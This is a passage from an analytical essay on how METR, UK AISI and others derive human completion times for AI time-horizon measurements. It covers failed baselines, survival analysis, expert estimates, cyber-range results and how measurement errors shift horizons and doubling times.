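The geometric mean is better for ranking tasks by difficulty, since one person's bad day has little effect on it. The arithmetic mean is better for estimating how much labour an AI system could replace. A company that assigns thirty jobs like the one above, ten to each of the three people, pays for 210 hours of work, whereas thirty times the geometric mean is only 120 hours.

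### Why METR leaves out failed attempts

Both averages need completion times, which failed attempts don't have. METR leaves out these attempts, which are common. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes and give two totals for the attempts, 558 for HCAST and RE-Bench together and about 460 for HCAST alone. The success rate is therefore 51% or 62%, depending on the total used. The 62% figure is probably more meaningful, because people on RE-Bench had no target score to reach.

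On the single-step actions, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. METR had already dropped five of its original 71 actions because more than one baseliner failed them.

Kwa and colleagues say they used only successes because it would be difficult to collect enough attempts to work out how success depends on time for each task. They also excluded failures because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of subject expertise.

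Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and they consider the bias worst on long tasks, where failures are most common. They think their length estimates for these tasks may be too low, which would make AI systems look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that counting the failures raises METR's time horizons by 28–47%.

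*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that different engineers probably succeeded on different tasks. If so, the human times come from whoever was best at each task, and METR's average baseliner, given unlimited time, would take longer.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised the related worry that timing only the people who finish a task hides how few people can do it. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes for people who can do it. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long, although far fewer people can, so the two tasks would look equally hard. The same could happen in security, where a badly designed cipher would count as a ten-minute task if a cryptographer broke it in ten minutes, even if most web testers never managed to.

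Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. AI systems can already answer questions that very few people can, but they have struggled with long sequences of ordinary steps. METR hopes that the time a suitably expert person needs comes closer to measuring those steps. This is a good reason to ignore the web testers' failures on the cipher, but a weaker reason to ignore another cryptographer's failure. Rein accepts that a failure by someone with reasonable expertise is evidence that the task is harder.

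### The time horizon of METR's own baseliners

METR counts every failed attempt by an AI system but not every failed attempt by a person. Kwa and colleagues tried treating the two alike by fitting the time-horizon curve to the human baseliners' successes and failures. They expected a human time horizon of about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about 1.5 hours.

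Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. They therefore don't accept the implication that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of around 110 minutes in the same paper, had already overtaken skilled professionals in 2025.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human data anyway. It notes that nobody has shown people succeed half the time on very long tasks, so a fixed 50% target may be a strange definition of human-level performance. It proposes finding the task length at which the AI system's success curve crosses the human one. For GPT-5, the curves cross at about 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. On 4.5-hour tasks, both the system and METR's baseliners would succeed roughly a third of the time. Measured this way, AI time horizons appear to double every 1.9 months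 instead of every 6.8.

The criticism of the 50% target is fair, but the point where the human and GPT-5 curves cross depends on the least reliable part of the human data, the long tasks, where people had the strongest reasons to quit. If they had persisted, the human curve would fall more slowly and overtake GPT-5's at a shorter task length. The fitted curve gives a 22% human success rate on 16-hour tasks, but this is weak evidence of what professionals could do with 16 hours, because METR paid for only eight.

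The post tests this objection by raising the 22% to 80%. Its projected date for AI overtaking the baseliners at every task length then becomes about seven months later, moving from September 2026 to April 2027. The shift is small, but it rests on an extrapolated trend that, as the post concedes, needs more data. To measure a meaningful human success rate, a study would have to pay people to keep trying, for example with a large bonus for success and none for speed.

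### Counting failures with survival analysis

Survival analysis is a standard method in medical research for handling censored observations, such as a patient who is still alive when a trial ends. Rein and Kwa both mention it as a way to use failed baselines.

Suppose five people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three succeed, after 2, 3 and 6 hours, and two are still working when time runs out. METR's rule takes the geometric mean of only the three successful times, which is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 6, or about 3.3 hours.

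The Kaplan–Meier method, the most common form of survival analysis, instead estimates the share of people who would still be working at each moment. Each time somebody finishes, it multiplies the current share by the fraction of people at work who did not finish just then:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all finishing times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of people who finish at a given time and nᵢ is the number still working just before it.

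| Time | Still working just before | Finish | Multiply by | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 3 hours | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 6 hours | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 0 | 1 | 40% |

The median is 6 hours, the first time at which the share drops to half or below. An AI system that solves the task would get credit for 6 hours of human work instead of 3.3.

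Comparing a median with a geometric mean could account for part of that difference, but including the failures also doubles the median, from 3 hours for the three successes alone to 6 hours for all five attempts. Fitting a lognormal curve with METR's spread of 0.78 to all five attempts, with each failure counted as "more than 8 hours", gives a geometric mean of 5.8 hours.

The successes-only rule can make a task look easier because more people fail it. If the person who finished after 6 hours had also run out of time, METR's rule would give the geometric mean of 2 and 3, or 2.4 hours. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of people still unfinished would stop at 60%, above half, so the median would be more than 8 hours.

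But with only five attempts, one person's result moved the Kaplan–Meier median from 6 hours to an unknown number above 8. Rein thinks METR would need more people per task to use failures effectively, and METR (2026) lists accounting for failures among the reasonable changes it had not yet been able to make.

### Not every failure means "more than eight hours"

The method can also handle someone who stops early. If one of the two people who failed had stopped after 2.5 hours, that person would count among those still working at 2 hours and drop out of the calculation before 3. The share would then fall to 53% at 3 hours and 27% at 6, and the median would still be 6 hours.

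This assumes that the person who quit would have done about as well as those who carried on. That might be true of someone called away to a meeting, but someone who quit because they were stuck would probably have needed longer, so the method would underestimate the time.

| What happened | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| Ran out of time while making progress | Count as longer than the limit |
| Left early for a better-paid task | Count as longer than the time spent, which reveals little |
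| Submitted a wrong answer | Count as longer than the time spent, if the person could have continued |
| Lacked the required speciality | Leave out, and report that the person did not match the task |
| Used a forbidden AI tool | Leave out |
| Lost the session to a technical fault | Leave out, or stop the clock and resume |

METR's principled reason is strongest in the fourth row. If the two people who failed in the example were web testers facing a cryptography puzzle, 3.3 hours is a better estimate of a cryptographer's time than 6 hours. But the evaluator should decide who lacks the speciality before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to explain away every failure as a lack of expertise.

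Software doesn't record these distinctions automatically. In UK AISI's tool, a baseliner who quits submits an empty answer, which is normally scored as incorrect, as a wrong flag would be. The tool also has a command for leaving notes, so an evaluator could ask baseliners to note why they stopped.

Failures also complicate comparisons between groups. The 2.2-fold speed-up among novices in the RAND trial covers only those who completed a challenge, and AI may have helped some slower novices finish. Their long times would raise the AI group's average, while equally slow novices without AI would fail and be left out of the other group's average. The true speed-up could then be larger than 2.2-fold. Treating everyone who ran out of time as needing longer than the limit would keep them in the comparison.

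On the harder attack chains, nearly everyone failed even with eight hours, so no method can derive a typical completion time from the attempts. METR faces the same problem when every baseliner fails a task. It knows each task is possible because someone has completed it at least once, often a METR staff member working under looser conditions. METR leaves those staff attempts out of its baseline counts and has a researcher estimate how long the task should take.

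## Can experts' estimates replace timed attempts?

When every baseliner fails a task, an expert's estimate may be the only available figure for how long the task would take a human. More often, evaluators use estimates because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive.

### Why evaluators rarely time people on the longest tasks

Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice for a Stanford study of expert hackers, offers participants $2,000 for about ten hours. At $200 an hour, three successful attempts at a 12-hour task cost $7,200. If half of all attempts fail after the full 12 hours, the evaluator has to pay for six, which costs $14,400. Paying an expert to spend an hour reading the task and its solution and then estimate how long it would take costs $200.

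Long tasks are also demanding for the people who attempt them. A single 12-hour task would use up the minimum time commitment that Lyptus Research asked of its recruits.

METR's early time horizons avoided most of this problem. The tasks behind them mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that AI systems have since outgrown those tasks, and that the longer tasks are fewer and more often have "guesstimated" human times. This is one reason Cotra doesn't take literally METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). Even that interval may be too narrow, since, as ErnestScribbler points out, METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, including the times METR estimated because nobody had succeeded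 at the task.

METR's November 2026 update adds tasks to the suite with far longer estimated human times than the original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR used to pay baseliners for at most eight hours per task, so it would have needed a different arrangement to time anyone on tasks this long. Kinniment and colleagues use both difficulty estimates and human baselines.

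### What an estimator has to imagine

Suppose an evaluator asks two penetration testers how long an expert would need to take over a company's network. One pictures a top specialist who already has a user's password and a folder of personal scripts. The other pictures an ordinary colleague starting from outside with standard tools. They might answer "five hours" and "three days" and both be right. A timed attempt fixes these details because a particular person does the task with particular tools. When asking for an estimate, the evaluator has to specify these details, or the estimator will assume them without saying so.

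Dead ends are harder to specify. An estimator usually has the solution at hand and can judge how long each step in it takes. But a person attempting the task doesn't know which approach is right. If several look equally promising and the person tries them in random order, then

expected time = k × (s + w × (m − 1)/2)

- k is the number of steps in the solution.
- s is the time needed to carry out the right approach at each step.
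- w is the time needed to rule out a wrong approach.
- m is the number of approaches that look promising at each step, including the right one. On average, the person tries (m − 1)/2 wrong ones first.

The table shows the result for an invented six-step attack in which carrying out the right approach or ruling out a wrong one takes an hour.

| Promising approaches at each step | Expected time |
|---|---|
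| 1 | 6 hours |
| 3 | 12 hours |
| 5 | 18 hours |

The written solution is the same in all three cases and looks like six hours of work. The task's designer is probably the worst judge of the difference between them, because the wrong approaches no longer look promising to someone who knows the answer.

Some researchers give these instructions to a language model instead of an expert. *BRIDGE* (2026), which aims to predict human completion times from AI models' performance, includes a prompt for estimating how long Cybench challenges take. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert analyst and CTF competitor and estimate the minutes "an experienced human security researcher" would need. It also asks whether specialised tools would take time to set up, and warns that CTF challenges often have "rabbit holes that consume time". This is more explicit than asking how long "a cyber expert"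 would take.

The prompt still leaves some room for interpretation. An experienced security researcher may never have entered a competition, and could be much slower at these puzzles than the competitor the model is supposed to imitate. The prompt also provides reference points, such as 300 to 600 minutes (5 to 10 hours) for expert challenges with complex attack chains. These make the estimates more consistent, but if one is too low, the estimates for all such challenges will probably be too low. The fastest team needed nearly 25 hours for Cybench's hardest challenge.

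Predicting human times from AI results is also risky. Three AI systems kept failing to write simple comments across ten files of METR's code, so a method based only on AI results would predict that people need a long time for this task. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes. Predicted times may be fine for filling occasional gaps, but if they supplied most of the human times in a study, they would hide the tasks on which people and AI systems differ most.

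### AISI's estimates for single tasks and for whole attacks

AISI bases its time horizons on its narrow suite, a set of self-contained tasks. Over a third of the tasks have timed baselines. For the rest, AISI uses expert estimates, which it says could be too high or too low.

Only six tasks in the suite last eight hours or more, and the longest lasts 12. AISI has just a few human baselines for them, yet these tasks matter most for judging the newest systems. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text an AI model reads and writes) per task. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

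With so few tasks, one bad estimate has a large effect. Suppose all six estimates are ten hours, but one task would really take a typical expert 40. The geometric mean of the true times is then 12.6 hours, about a quarter higher than the ten hours AISI would assume. With 60 such tasks and one equally bad estimate, the geometric mean would be only 2% higher.

AISI's 14-hour figure for its 32-step company network, "The Last Ones", is also an estimate. The best run reported in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* completed 22 steps, which average about 16 minutes of estimated expert time each. The remaining ten average about 48 minutes.

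AISI converted 22 steps into six hours, which suggests that it has a time for each step or stage. This is a sensible way to estimate a long attack, because an expert can judge a 30-minute step more easily than a 14-hour operation. But the sum may leave out the time a person spends between steps looking for the next move. In the invented six-step attack, adding up the steps would miss between half and two thirds of the total time if each step had three to five promising approaches.

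AISI could check such a figure by timing different experts on separate stages, without paying anyone to work 14 hours in a row. One expert could start at the beginning, another from a network where the first ten steps are already complete, and a third from a later stage, each with only the information an attacker would have by then. The sum of their times would include dead ends within each stage, but not the delay from mistakes that only cause trouble later, such as overlooking a password in the first hour that the attacker needs in the ninth.

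AISI says it doesn't use its ranges to calculate time horizons because it had only two, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The 14-hour estimate for "The Last Ones" therefore doesn't affect AISI's published horizons, but it does affect how readers interpret a completed range. The estimate has to be accurate to support the natural conclusion that Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones", could do 14 hours of expert work.

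### Estimating an attack that nobody planned

Experts cannot make step-by-step estimates in advance for AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, because there is no written solution for them to read. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has no deliberately planted route to compromise and has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones".

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The attacker starts on a machine with the usual hacking tools and access to the network, but no account on the company's systems. The goal is to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research division's chief administrator account. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra did this in every completed run.

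To estimate the human time beforehand, an expert would have had to guess whether a route existed, then how long someone would take to find it. The designers had tried to close every route, so they were poorly placed to answer. They also misjudged how long the range would hold up against AI. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Although this misjudgement was about AI rather than people, it came from the organisation that knew the network best.

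After an AI system succeeds, an estimator can at least read the record of what it did, but may be tempted to estimate only the time needed for the route that worked. A person would also have spent time on different hypotheses, many of them wrong. Zorz writes that the systems formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. Few people are expert in all three fields, so the estimator also has to decide whether to assume one exceptional specialist or a team, and whether three people working for two days count as two days or six.

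The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the AI systems make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. An estimate based on the intended design would have included time for those break-ins and credited the AI systems with work they skipped. Timing a person would have measured the network AISI actually built, including the misconfigured router. Even if the person hadn't noticed the shortcut, the result would have been a fair measure of how long that person needed.

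The times in news reports about Zero Energy are how long the AI systems took. Constantin gives 5 hours 18 minutes for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and medians of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A reader used to time horizons could easily take the first figure to mean that the attack would take a person about five hours. These figures also can't be reliably converted into human hours. If people were four times slower than AI, the same attack would take a person 62 hours based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median and 170 hours based on GPT-6 Astra's.

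### The Lyptus study

Lyptus Research ran the largest security study built on METR's method, with 291 tasks and ten professionals. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of about three hours in that study with a budget of two million tokens per task, according to The Decoder.

Ten professionals are clearly better than the single expert Peters originally planned to pay for estimates, because they cover more specialities and a researcher can see how much they disagree. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have all read the solution and may all forget to allow for dead ends.

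Ten people probably couldn't have completed timed attempts at every task. Lyptus offered 30 hours of work only to strong matches, but even if all ten people had worked that long, the total would have been 300 hours, or about one hour for a single attempt at each task. Some tasks are terminal commands that take seconds, which leaves more time for others. But measuring a three-hour horizon requires a good number of tasks around and above that length, and three attempts at each of 50 three-hour tasks would alone take 450 hours.

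That fits Clark's description of the human times as "calibrated" estimates, though "calibrated" can mean quite different things. Researchers might time professionals on some of the tasks, compare those times with the estimates, and correct the remaining estimates by the average error, which ties them to measured work. Or professionals might look through a list of proposed times and change those that seem wrong. This replaces one judgement with a better-informed one, which is worthwhile, but it can't reveal an error that most professionals share.

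GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed it ten million tokens per task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, lists no task with a human time above 6.8 hours. If that is right, the 10.5-hour figure is longer than any task in the study, so it depends on the fitted curve holding beyond the longest tasks as well as on the human times for those tasks.

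### How accurate are experts' estimates?

The clearest test comes from *APEX-Agents* (2026), a collection of tasks for AI agents in consulting, investment banking and corporate law, written by professionals with 12.9 years' experience on average. Experts who had neither created nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. These tasks took 1.37 hours on average, and the average estimate for them was 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. The paper gives 33% because it compares the true time for the 96 tasks with the average estimate for the whole collection, 1.82 hours.

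An error of 24% is small compared with the differences between people, but it is an error in the average, and estimates for single tasks could be much less accurate. If an expert estimates one hour for a task that takes two, and two hours for a task that takes one, the average is correct but both estimates are wrong by a factor of two. A time-horizon study needs accurate times for individual tasks because it uses them to tell hard tasks from easy ones.

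The estimates for SWE-bench Verified, which concern software engineering, were by contrast too low, partly because they assumed an engineer who already knew the code. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that experts guess too high or too low. Office tasks of an hour or two also differ greatly from breaking into a network. Consultants and lawyers know roughly how long a report takes to write, and writing one involves few dead ends. In security, the search for a flaw can take most of the time, so underestimates seem more likely, at least from people who have seen the solution.

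Timed attempts have errors too, so an expert's estimate should be compared with the few attempts an evaluator can afford. METR's figure for the spread between attempts implies that about two thirds fall within a factor of 2.2 of a task's typical time. If an expert's estimates are that close equally often, and are too high as often as too low, one estimate provides about as much information as one timed attempt and costs much less.

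The most important condition is that estimates err high as often as low. Averaging over many tasks reduces independent errors, but not an error that all the estimators share. With independent errors of this size, the average over 100 tasks would typically be off by about 8%, and the average over six tasks by a factor of about 1.4. But if every estimator forgets the dead ends and so halves the time, the average over 100 tasks will also be half of what it should be. Peters's reliance on first solve times probably caused a shared error of this kind.

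For very long tasks, an estimate can even be better than a timed attempt. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares two hypothetical tasks. One takes people anywhere between 1 and 10 hours, with every duration equally likely, and the other anywhere between 1 and 100. The contributor points out that the two would get about the same human time if both had timed baselines. With an eight-hour limit, the arithmetic works out as follows:

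| | Task taking 1 to 10 hours | Task taking 1 to 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 5.5 hours | 50.5 hours |
| Share of people who finish within 8 hours | 78% | 7% |
| Average time of those who finish | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |

An expert who looked at the second task and estimated "about 30 hours" would be wrong by 40%, while the timed figure would be wrong by a factor of 11. Evaluators can reduce the error in the timed figure by taking failed attempts into account, but when 93% of people fail, this would show only that the typical time is well over eight hours.

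The same contributor is no great believer in estimates, however, and particularly distrusts METR's estimates for the task they wrote themselves.

### Checking estimates against a few long attempts

Evaluators who already have timed baselines can use them to check experts' estimates without timing anyone again. AISI, for instance, could ask experts to estimate times for tasks on which it has already timed people, without showing them the recorded times. Comparing the two would show whether the experts tend to guess high or low, and which of them to trust.

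Most timed tasks are short, though, and a correction that suits short tasks may be badly wrong for long ones. The SWE-bench Verified estimates were too low by a factor of eight on the easiest tasks but by only about a tenth on longer ones. The correction for the easiest tasks would raise a 12-hour estimate to about 100 hours, while the correction for longer tasks would raise it to about 13.

An evaluator with a limited budget should probably spend a good part of it on a few long tasks, even though the same money would buy many more short attempts. With 300 hours of expert time, for example, the evaluator could use 144 for three 12-hour attempts at each of four long tasks, and the other 156 for shorter tasks. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates precisely, but they are enough to reveal that the estimates for long tasks are too low by a factor of three.

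Attempting a task also exposes faults in it. The experts who attempted the 96 office tasks found minor problems with the instructions, scoring or task information in 10% of the tasks, which the *APEX-Agents* researchers then fixed. A security task with a similar fault might be impossible, or much easier than its designers intended, and an estimator who only reads the description would be unlikely to notice.

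## How far do these choices move an AI system's measured time horizon?

If experts underestimate the time every task takes by a factor of three, AI systems look less capable than they are, but their measured rate of progress is still correct. If experts underestimate only the long tasks, the measured rate is also wrong. Both results follow from the time-horizon formula.

### Multiplying every human time by the same number

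Suppose an evaluator switches to practitioners who need k times as long for every task. The AI system's successes and failures haven't changed, so the best-fitting curve still gives each task the same probability of success. To do that, it needs a horizon k times as long:

β(log(kh) − log(kt)) = β(log h − log t)

The log k terms cancel and the slope β stays the same, so the 80% horizon is also multiplied by k. If practitioners were twice as fast, k would be one half, and AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would become 8 minutes.

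Using faster practitioners shortens every system's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. Suppose three systems come out 4.7 months apart, with horizons of 4, 8 and 16 minutes. Measured against practitioners who are twice as fast, their horizons are 2, 4 and 8 minutes, which still double every 4.7 months. This holds only if the evaluator uses the same kind of practitioner for every system. If the evaluator uses the faster practitioners only for the newest system, its measured horizon is 8 minutes, the same as its predecessor's.

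The doubling time affects long-range forecasts much more than the starting horizon does. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

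### Errors that grow with task length

An error in human times can also grow with task length. A simple model replaces each human time t with c·t^γ, where c is a constant and γ (gamma) controls how the error changes with length. If γ is 1, all times are multiplied by c. If γ is above 1, the times for long tasks are multiplied by a larger factor than those for short tasks.

The fit again reproduces the old probabilities, this time with a horizon of c·h^γ and a slope of β/γ:

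(β/γ)(log(c·h^γ) − log(c·t^γ)) = (β/γ) × γ(log h − log t) = β(log h − log t)

When the old horizon doubles, the new one grows by a factor of 2^γ, or γ doublings, so the new doubling time is the old one divided by γ. With γ = 1.2, a doubling time of 4.7 months becomes 3.9 months.

A γ of 1.2 is already a large error. The table assumes that the times are correct for one-minute tasks.

| Recorded human time | Corrected time (γ = 1.2) | Correction factor |
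|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.6 |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours 11 minutes | 2.5 |
| 16 hours 40 minutes | 66 hours | 4.0 |

The longest time is wrong by a factor of four, yet the doubling time changes by less than a fifth.

In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, the estimated human time rises about 31-fold from the easiest tasks to the one-to-four-hour tasks, but the time METR's contractors took rises only fourfold. Converting the estimates into contractor times therefore requires an exponent γ of about log 4 / log 31, or 0.40.

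Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled every 70 days, and correcting this by dividing by 0.40 gives about 173 days. METR found a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models on its own tasks, so the correction removes most of the disagreement but overshoots a little. That is a good result for a correction based on only six timed tasks, though it may be partly luck.

### What happens in METR's data

In a reanalysis published with its code in November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how much such errors affect the horizons and doubling times. The reanalysis accounted for three sources of uncertainty in the human times: failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the rough estimates for tasks that nobody completed.

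Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, which is small compared with their existing width. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, already ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The horizons moved much more. In the uniform case, a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people (k equal to 2.3 or 1/2.3) changes them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If security professionals vary as much as METR's baseliners, the three-hour horizon from the Lyptus study could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.9 hours, depending on how fast the reference practitioner is.

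An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, so the error amounts to roughly four months of progress. That is a large error for comparing two systems released in the same season, but a very small one for forecasting the 2030s.

Counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, but this hardly affects the trend. Without that change, horizons doubled nearly 12 times, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Even if the weakest system's horizon rose by 28% and the strongest's by 47%, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling.

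The doubling time is less stable when researchers change the definition of a horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human success rate as the target, which cuts the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9 months without changing any of the human times.

ErnestScribbler also notes that stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, a bias the analysis could not test. If typical baseliners set the time for half-hour tasks, but only people twice as fast finish the eight-hour ones, a typical baseliner would need 16 hours for those. An AI system's progress from half-hour to eight-hour tasks would then look like four doublings, but it would be five when measured against a typical baseliner. The true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the published one.

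Testing this would require data on how the same people performed on different tasks, to tell whether a short completion time reflects a fast person or an easy task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. Until someone does the test, the "less than 10%" figure covers only the errors that the reanalysis could examine.

### The long tasks that nobody timed

In the list of limitations published by METR, Kwa argues that even errors that vary with task length shouldn't change the doubling time much, because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000. The formula supports this. If a threefold error builds up evenly over that range, γ is 1 + log 3 / log 10,000, or 1.12, and a doubling time of 4.7 months falls to 4.2 months.

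Kwa also passes on an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no timed baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The 10,000-fold range does little to limit the effect of errors here, because horizons cover only a small part of it in any one year. They rose about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper. The table shows how a threefold error would change that rise if it affected only the newest systems' horizons.

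| Length of the long tasks | Actual rise in nine months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 6-fold | 3.5 months |
| Three times as long as recorded | 18-fold | 2.2 months |
| A third as long as recorded | 2-fold | 9 months |

This case is extreme, since a real error would probably build up more gradually. But it shows that an estimate of recent acceleration can be very unreliable even when the long-run trend in the same data is robust.

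Many of the human times are open to this kind of error. Excluding single-step actions, 96 tasks in METR's enlarged suite have lengths that come from human baselines, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). For the other 66 (41%), the task's creator or an author familiar with the task forecast the length. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor distrusts METR's estimates because METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

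Errors in human times on long tasks matter even more for forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit about equally well and are similar over the past, but their forecasts differ widely. A modest correction to the longest human times could change which curve appears to fit best.

### Random errors are harmless only in the middle of the range

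Some errors are random, as when one task's baseliners happen to be slow and another's fast. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by multiplying every human time by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of baseliners' times. They did this 10,000 times and recalculated when AI systems would reach a one-month horizon. Kwa describes the effect as minimal. The team also found its results largely robust to using only the fastest or only the slowest time for each task.

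A year later, the newest systems were close to the top of the task range, where random errors no longer cancel out. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that take five hours and four that take 15. By chance, the baseliners for four of the five-hour tasks are three times too slow, so the evaluator records these as 15-hour tasks. A system that solves every task that really takes five hours, and none that really takes 15, then appears to solve half of the 15-hour tasks, so its measured 50% horizon is 15 hours.

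The opposite mistake would make a long task look short, but there are usually fewer very long tasks to mislabel. And if the suite has nothing longer than 15 hours, evaluators can't use longer tasks to detect the error.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how much noise in human task times affects measured time horizons. It finds that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of three for single timed attempts. METR then added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise.

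For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. The 50% horizons of systems released before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. If the correction is right, the measured 50% horizons were too long for the newest systems but about right for older ones, so recent progress was slower than it looked.

The correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A cruder check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent horizons by only 10–15%. METR also left failed baselines out of its correction, and including them would push the horizons back up.

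METR thinks the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than any of these analysis choices, often a factor of two in each direction. Timing people more carefully cannot remove that uncertainty.

### Relabelling a five-minute task as a 20-minute task

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, using the same curve for all 26 AI systems. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

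Where the curve is flat, the exact human time makes little difference to the predicted chance of success. Relabelling a five-minute task as a 20-minute one barely changes the prediction, but relabelling a one-hour task as a four-hour one changes it a lot.

Horizons in the flat stretch are very unstable for the same reason, as two invented systems show:

| | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 25-minute tasks | 50% horizon |
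|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 46% | 3 minutes |
| System B | 54% | 50% | 25 minutes |

A difference of four percentage points in success rate produces an eightfold difference in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's largest corrections were for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

Even with a flat stretch in the curve, a uniform error in human times changes every horizon by the same factor. If every human time doubles, the flat stretch moves to between 4 and 60 minutes, and every horizon doubles. But the flat stretch undermines comparisons between studies with different reference practitioners, since 10 minutes of an elite team's time and 10 minutes of a contractor's time may lie on different parts of the curve.

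Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI system an ability score that is not expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. This suggests that the ranking of AI systems and the distances between them come mostly from the systems' own results, while the human times mainly supply the unit. The human times still influence the scores somewhat, because the statistical model uses them to estimate each task's difficulty.

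The curve's shape beyond 30 hours is unknown. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line.

### How much of this applies to security?

The two formulas also hold for security tasks, because they depend only on the time-horizon equation. The measured results apply less readily to security tasks, because ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, METR's noise tests and the flat stretch are all based on METR's mostly software tasks, and the SWE-bench case is entirely software.

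A security study can easily have a more harmful pattern of errors. Peters's human times for terminal commands were mostly estimates of ordinary use, while the times for the hardest challenges came from the fastest competition teams, so the reference practitioner changes from an ordinary user to an elite team as the tasks get longer.

Suppose a study like this finds that AI horizons rise from 6 seconds to 6 minutes, doubling every five months. That is 5.9 doublings in about 30 months. If the competition times are five times too short for a working professional, but the command times are right, the last horizon should be about 30 minutes. The systems would then have made 8.2 doublings in the same period, or one every 3.6 months. This 28% drop in doubling time is far larger than any change ErnestScribbler found in METR's data.

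Nobody knows whether security tasks have a flat stretch, meaning a range of human times over which AI difficulty barely changes. AISI and Lyptus could check by plotting AI difficulty against human time for their own tasks. If security tasks do have a flat stretch at similar lengths, Peters's six-minute horizon falls inside it, and a small difference in success rates may explain much of the gap between that figure and METR's 60 minutes for software.

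### Why the factors for skill, context and tools don't multiply

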